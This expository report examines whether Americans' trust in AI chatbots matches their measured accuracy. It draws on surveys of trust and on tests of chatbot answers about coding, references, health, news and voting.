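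None of these questions is about accuracy. People were much more positive about usefulness. In Pew's survey, 30 per cent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5 per cent said they hurt it. The figures for keeping informed were similar. But about seven in ten expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and about six in ten had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. These views are consistent with one another and with using ChatGPT every day.

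Anthropic (2026) found similar worries when it surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025. The most common fears were job loss (64 per cent) and becoming mentally dependent on AI (56 per cent). Both fears could grow as AI becomes more accurate, because it would be better able to do people's jobs and they would be more tempted to let it think for them. According to oracore.dev's *Anthropic's survey turns AI anxiety into policy*, 75 per cent rated AI as good as people or better at research, yet nearly half wanted no AI in their own work. Better accuracy would do little to persuade people who object to AI because they don't want it in their work.

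Trust in those responsible for AI can also change for reasons unrelated to the technology. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 70 to 61 per cent. Among Democrats, it rose by 20 points to 74 per cent. Supporters of both parties use chatbots about equally (49 and 50 per cent), so a change in the chatbots can hardly explain these opposite shifts. The switch from a Democratic to a Republican president in January 2025 is a much more likely cause. If a survey combined confidence in regulation and belief in accuracy into a single trust score, these shifts would look like changes of opinion about AI.

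Younger adults use chatbots most and are the most pessimistic.

| Age | Use chatbots | Expect AI to affect society negatively | Expect AI to affect society positively | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% | 8% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% | 12% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% | 21% |

Using chatbots doesn't seem to explain the youngest adults' pessimism, because people aged 30 to 49 use them almost as much and are hardly more negative than people aged 50 to 64. The youngest adults may be thinking about something else, such as finding a first job. Older people's uncertainty also accounts for some of the difference. Gottfried and colleagues also asked people who don't use chatbots why not. Most cited possible inaccuracy as a reason, but the most common major reason was lack of interest.

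*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May survey of Americans in which 39 per cent of people who used language models felt they were becoming too dependent on them for answers, and 22 per cent had at some point felt manipulated. These figures don't measure how many actually were too dependent or manipulated. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people whom the model was persuading noticed no bias.

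Rainie and Anderson also report that 65 per cent of adults had used a language model in the past week, while only 49 per cent had told Pew three months earlier that they used chatbots at all. Use is unlikely to have grown that much in three months, so much of the difference probably comes from how the two surveys chose their samples and worded their questions. Trust is a vaguer concept than use, so if surveys can differ by 16 points on use, a change of a few points in trust means little unless the same researchers asked the same question both times.

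### Does knowing more about AI raise trust?

People who know more about AI usually say they trust it more. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 60 per cent of people with some training or education in AI were willing to trust it, compared with 37 per cent of those with none. Gottfried and colleagues found a weaker link in the United States. Of adults who had heard a lot about AI, 20 per cent expected it to be good for society, compared with 13 per cent of those who had heard a little. Almost the same share of each group expected it to be bad (39 and 41 per cent). The main difference was that fewer of those who had heard a lot were unsure.

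Neither survey shows that learning about AI makes people trust it. People who like AI are more likely to take a course in it or read about it, and people with higher incomes are more likely both to like AI and to learn about it. Gillespie and colleagues could have tested whether training changes trust by offering it to a random half of their respondents and comparing the two halves afterwards.

Knowledge could be useful without changing trust if it led people to check answers more. Gillespie and colleagues looked at what predicted "critical engagement" among employees, which included verifying AI output and considering a tool's limitations. The strongest predictor was AI literacy, their combined measure of training, knowledge and skill, and more literate employees checked more (0.41). More trusting employees checked less once the researchers allowed for literacy and other factors (−0.24 on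 the same scale).

This supports the claim that trusting users are less careful, and it suggests that teaching people about AI needn't make them careless even if it makes them more trusting. But the analysis relied entirely on employees' own accounts, and people who consider themselves knowledgeable may also like to think that they check things. In the full survey, 55 per cent said they could evaluate the accuracy of AI responses, although 61 per cent had no training. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read a model's explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

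Experts are far more optimistic about AI than the public. *A 50-Point Gap* reports, from Stanford University's annual review of AI, that 73 per cent of American experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23 per cent of the public. For medical care, the figures were 84 and 44 per cent. According to a summary of Wiblin's interview with a research director at Pew, experts are also much more willing to trust AI with important decisions, though only 51 per cent of them were willing. Experts may be more optimistic because they know more about AI, or because many of them chose to work on it and earn their living from it. But both groups expected little good from AI in elections, news and personal relationships.

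The public may be wary of AI because people don't realise how capable it has become. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the views of American adults with those of staff at Anthropic, who see more of the technology than almost anyone. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff were surveyed in August 2026, and the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now.

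Staff expected faster progress than the public did. Ninety-one per cent of staff expected AI to be able to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel prize by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of the staff expected it to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. Among people who used AI at work, 59 per cent of staff and 26 per cent of other Americans said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less.

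So the public's low trust doesn't seem to come from an outdated idea of what AI can do. But people can know that an assistant can do a task without knowing how often it gets the task wrong. Someone may correctly believe that an assistant can check a list of medicines for interactions, but have no idea whether it misses an interaction in one list in five or one in five hundred. The public's agreement with Anthropic's staff also doesn't show that the public is right, because the staff could be mistaken and have an interest in thinking well of their product.

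## Do people trust AI most where it is most accurate?

To test properly whether people trust AI most where it is most accurate, researchers would ask people how often they think their assistant is right about each kind of question, then test the same assistant on questions like the ones they ask. Most studies measure only trust or only accuracy. Comparing the two kinds of study for coding, references, health, news and voting gives a rough answer, but they usually cover different people, products and dates.

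### Coding and references

*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science. The students rated their trust in ChatGPT for each of eleven tasks from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). Summarising scored 3.05, explaining 3.02 and coding 3.01. Finding sources scored lowest, at 2.19.

This order makes sense. A model that has learned what references look like can produce one to a paper that doesn't exist. With code, users often find out quickly whether the answer was right. Tom, a computer science student, trusted ChatGPT to debug his programs because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people adjusted to an advisor's record only when they had this kind of feedback. But the feedback is incomplete, because a program can work and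 still have a security flaw that its author never notices.

Bouyzourn and Birch didn't test ChatGPT's code or references, so we can't tell whether a trust rating of 3.01 for coding was too high or too low. The right level of trust has also risen since then. Tom wouldn't trust ChatGPT with more than 30 or 40 lines of code because it lost track of what it was doing. Current models write whole programs, so anyone who still judges them by that experience trusts them too little.

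The students mostly distrusted ChatGPT's references, but those who trusted them more also tended to trust ChatGPT more overall. The correlation was 0.312, the strongest for any task, compared with 0.092 for coding. Bouyzourn and Birch see this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically, and suggest that students may have mistaken confident answers for accurate ones.

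Another explanation fits the data at least as well. Students who had caught ChatGPT inventing references may have rated it lower both for references and overall. Ishaan, a postgraduate, had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, but then he looked up its references and found that they didn't exist. On that evidence, he decided he couldn't trust it "for more complex situations". The correlation is also modest, accounting for only about a tenth of the differences in overall trust.

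Some lawyers have trusted AI-generated citations that they should have checked. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. Other courts have since penalised lawyers for the same mistake. These rulings don't show how often lawyers rely on invented cases, because they cover only the filings in which somebody noticed the error.

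### Health

In June 2026, 34 per cent of American adults said they used chatbots for health (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Pew Research Center). A quarter of adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, and 15 per cent to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of those who used chatbots for health, 47 per cent found the information extremely or very helpful, and 5 per cent found it unhelpful.

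People can find an answer helpful without thinking it especially accurate. Healthcare Dive describes an earlier Pew survey in which only 18 per cent rated chatbots' health information as extremely or very accurate, while nearly half called chatbots very convenient. Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information* reports that doctors and other providers got the best ratings for quality. Many people therefore seem to rely on chatbots for health information because they are quick and easy to use, without greatly trusting them.

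Whether these users underrate chatbots depends on whether accuracy means how well a chatbot does alone or how well people do with its help. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, models alone identified conditions far better than lay people using them did. Someone who judges a chatbot by what they get out of it may have good reason to be unimpressed, even if the model could do much better with a fuller description. The Pew respondents may also have used better models than the old ones in that trial.

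People are more confident in their own ability to spot errors. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports a June poll by KFF, a health research organisation, in which 29 per cent of Americans used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17 per cent in 2024. Of these users, 56 per cent were confident that they could tell true information from false. People with this confidence have little reason to check an answer, but many of them are probably wrong about their ability, since lay people in the study by Shekar and colleagues rated inaccurate AI answers about as trustworthy as doctors' replies.

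Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people about where they found health information online. Just 63 had used chatbots. Only about 19 per cent of those 63 cross-checked what the chatbot told them, while 48 per cent followed its advice. Even if everyone who cross-checked also followed the advice, nearly three in ten chatbot users followed it without checking.

Both figures were lower than those for search engines, health websites, forums and social media. Less checking therefore doesn't clearly mean more trust, because people who have decided to ignore an answer don't need to check it. The survey included so few chatbot users that the true share who cross-check could be anywhere from about 11 to 31 per cent.

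### News

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how leading AI assistants answer questions about the news. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers in 14 languages. According to EBU (2025), 20 per cent of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

The better-known figure from the same test, 45 per cent, is the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from DW, a German broadcaster that took part, gives it as the share of cases in which assistants misrepresent news content. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) notes that 31 per cent of answers had problems with sourcing, so an answer could count towards the 45 per cent because it gave the wrong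 source, or none, for a true statement. The 20 per cent figure is therefore the better guide to whether the facts are right.

Polls on trust are less specific. In a poll of 1,036 American adults reported in AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 9 per cent were extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual, and 49 per cent had little or no confidence in it. Only 20 per cent thought such information was easy to verify.

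Trust and accuracy have at least moved in the same direction. In 2024, about two-thirds of American adults had little or no confidence in AI-generated information, according to ABC News' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*. The share of answers in which the BBC found significant problems fell from 51 per cent in its first test to 37 per cent in the larger one (EBU and BBC). These changes are consistent with people noticing that answers were improving. However, daily chatbot use also nearly doubled between the two American polls, from 6 to 11 per cent (AP-NORC, 2026), and familiarity could have raised confidence even without better answers.

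Some distrust of AI answers about the news may be distrust of the news itself. An accurate summary of an article won't reassure a reader who thinks the newspaper made the story up. Advanced Television cites the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, in which overall trust in news had fallen to 37 per cent, its lowest level since 2015.

Readers could protect themselves from bad sourcing by opening the links, but only one in four ChatGPT users say they do (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The true share may be lower, since people tend to overstate how often they check things.

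The alternatives to AI also make mistakes. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the false stories. Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy, told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine. A person can reasonably lack confidence in a chatbot that misses a quarter of false stories and still prefer it to searching alone.

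### Voting

Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven AI products. It took the wording from Google's search suggestions, so the questions resembled what people type. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that in an October sample, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Some errors would have done little damage, but 5.9 per cent of answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step.

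de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, found a similar rate when they tested six models in June for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation. They asked each model 15 questions about voting in each of ten states. In English, 12 per cent of answers were wrong or outdated. Meta's model, Muse Spark, twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, when it was the 3rd. Another 16 per cent of answers were correct as far as they went but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. In Spanish, only 55 per cent of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71 per cent in English.

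Other tests produced much higher failure rates, mainly because they counted different things. Forum AI, which evaluates AI models, found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of four chatbots' answers about elections. It also found that 90 per cent of the answers "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection", according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). States United, a nonprofit that works on elections, found that ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete nearly 90 per cent of the time. A list that omits one minor candidate contains no false statement, but it is a poor guide for anyone who would have voted for that candidate.

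Chatbots also struggled with harder tasks. The Washington Post had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 voter guides for addresses across the United States (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). In 48 per cent of cases, they failed to say which congressional district the address was in. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office.

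In June, 57 per cent of American voters trusted AI little or not at all to give accurate and unbiased information on this subject, according to The Center Square's *Poll* (2026). Pew found in October that 8 per cent of adults had used AI for information about the 2026 election, most of them to learn about candidates or issues (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). Schaul and Duncan cite another survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI to look up election information. That question seems to have covered any past election, while Pew's covered only 2026, but the size of the gap suggests that the samples or the wording differed in other ways too.

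Caution seems justified here, because voters can get the correct deadline free from their state's election website. An assistant that is sometimes wrong could still be useful if it sent people there, but States United found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's website in only 39.4 per cent of answers, and Google's AI did so in 55.6 per cent.

Chatbots' errors in tests don't necessarily leave voters worse informed. About one in eight British voters turned to chatbots for answers around the 2024 general election. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, found little evidence that this made people less informed. People may ask easier questions than testers do, or the sources they would otherwise have used may be no better. But the study looked at knowledge of political issues, and a voter can know a lot about those and still have the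 wrong date for returning a postal ballot.

### How well the measurements match

For each use of AI, the table lists a measurement of trust or checking next to one of accuracy. The last column rates how closely the two measurements match in the people, products, dates and questions they cover.

| Use | Trust or checking | Accuracy | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Students' average rating: 3.01 out of 5 | The same study didn't test it | None |
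| References | Students' average rating: 2.19 out of 5 | The same study didn't test it, but courts have caught invented cases | Very weak |
| Health | 18% rate the information highly accurate; about 19% of 63 users cross-checked | Older models named a relevant condition 95% of the time alone, and under 35% with lay users | Weak: different models, people and dates |
| News | 9% highly confident in information from AI, 49% not confident | 20% of answers had major accuracy problems | Weak: Americans' views of all AI information beside a test in 18 countries |
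| Voting | 57% of voters trust AI little or not at all | 12–14% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated | Fair: same country and year, but different questions |

Only the students' ratings allow a fair ranking of tasks by trust, because the same people rated every task on the same scale. The other figures can't show whether Americans trust AI more for health than for news. Asking whether information is "very accurate" will produce a different number from asking whether people are "very confident" in it, even if each person trusts AI equally on both subjects.

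Like the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, these polls didn't measure how often people think AI is right, so they can't show whether trust is too high or too low.

Even the voting comparison is flawed, because The Center Square asked voters about accuracy and bias together. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that in Forum AI's test, the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. A conservative who believes that ChatGPT gives the right deadlines but slants its account of the candidates could truthfully say they distrust it, and that answer wouldn't show how accurate they think it is on deadlines.

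The tests may also make AI look less accurate than it is in everyday use. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly because their voting rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which makes outdated answers more likely. Their questions may have had the opposite effect, because they were all clear and complete, whereas real users often leave out details the model needs.

### Trust in a task and trust in a product

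A user who knows how accurate chatbots are on average at each task can still badly misjudge the one they use. In Gardner's October sample, ChatGPT was wrong or outdated on one voting question in ten, Copilot on one in four and Claude on one in three. The average error rate across all seven products was 14 per cent, so if each gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7 per cent. Someone who expected the 14 per cent average from every product would be slightly too wary of ChatGPT, but would meet more than twice as many errors as expected with Claude.

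de la Fuente and colleagues also found large differences between models. In English, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for Grok 4.3, 64 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 61 per cent for Muse Spark. They asked each question only once, so small gaps mean little. They also reached every model except Muse Spark through the interface that developers use, which may lack safeguards that companies add to their consumer apps. Ordinary users of Claude or Grok may therefore have got better answers than these figures suggest.

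Pollsters mostly ask about "AI" or "chatbots", so their results can't show whether Claude's users are warier about voting than ChatGPT's. In the Edinburgh study, students who trusted ChatGPT more also tended to trust language models in general more (a correlation of 0.587), which suggests that people don't distinguish very sharply between products. Some may have used several models and found them similar, while others may have formed an opinion of one and applied it to the rest.

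Users would find it hard to do much better, because a product's results on one task are a poor guide to its results on another. Gemini did worst in the EBU's news test, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, which the EBU attributes largely to poor sourcing. In June 2026, a newer Gemini came second of six in the voting test. The model may have improved, or it may be better at questions about voting. The graders in the voting test also didn't mark answers down for citing poor sources. A reader who had seen the news results and switched from Gemini to Claude might have ended up with worse answers about how to vote.
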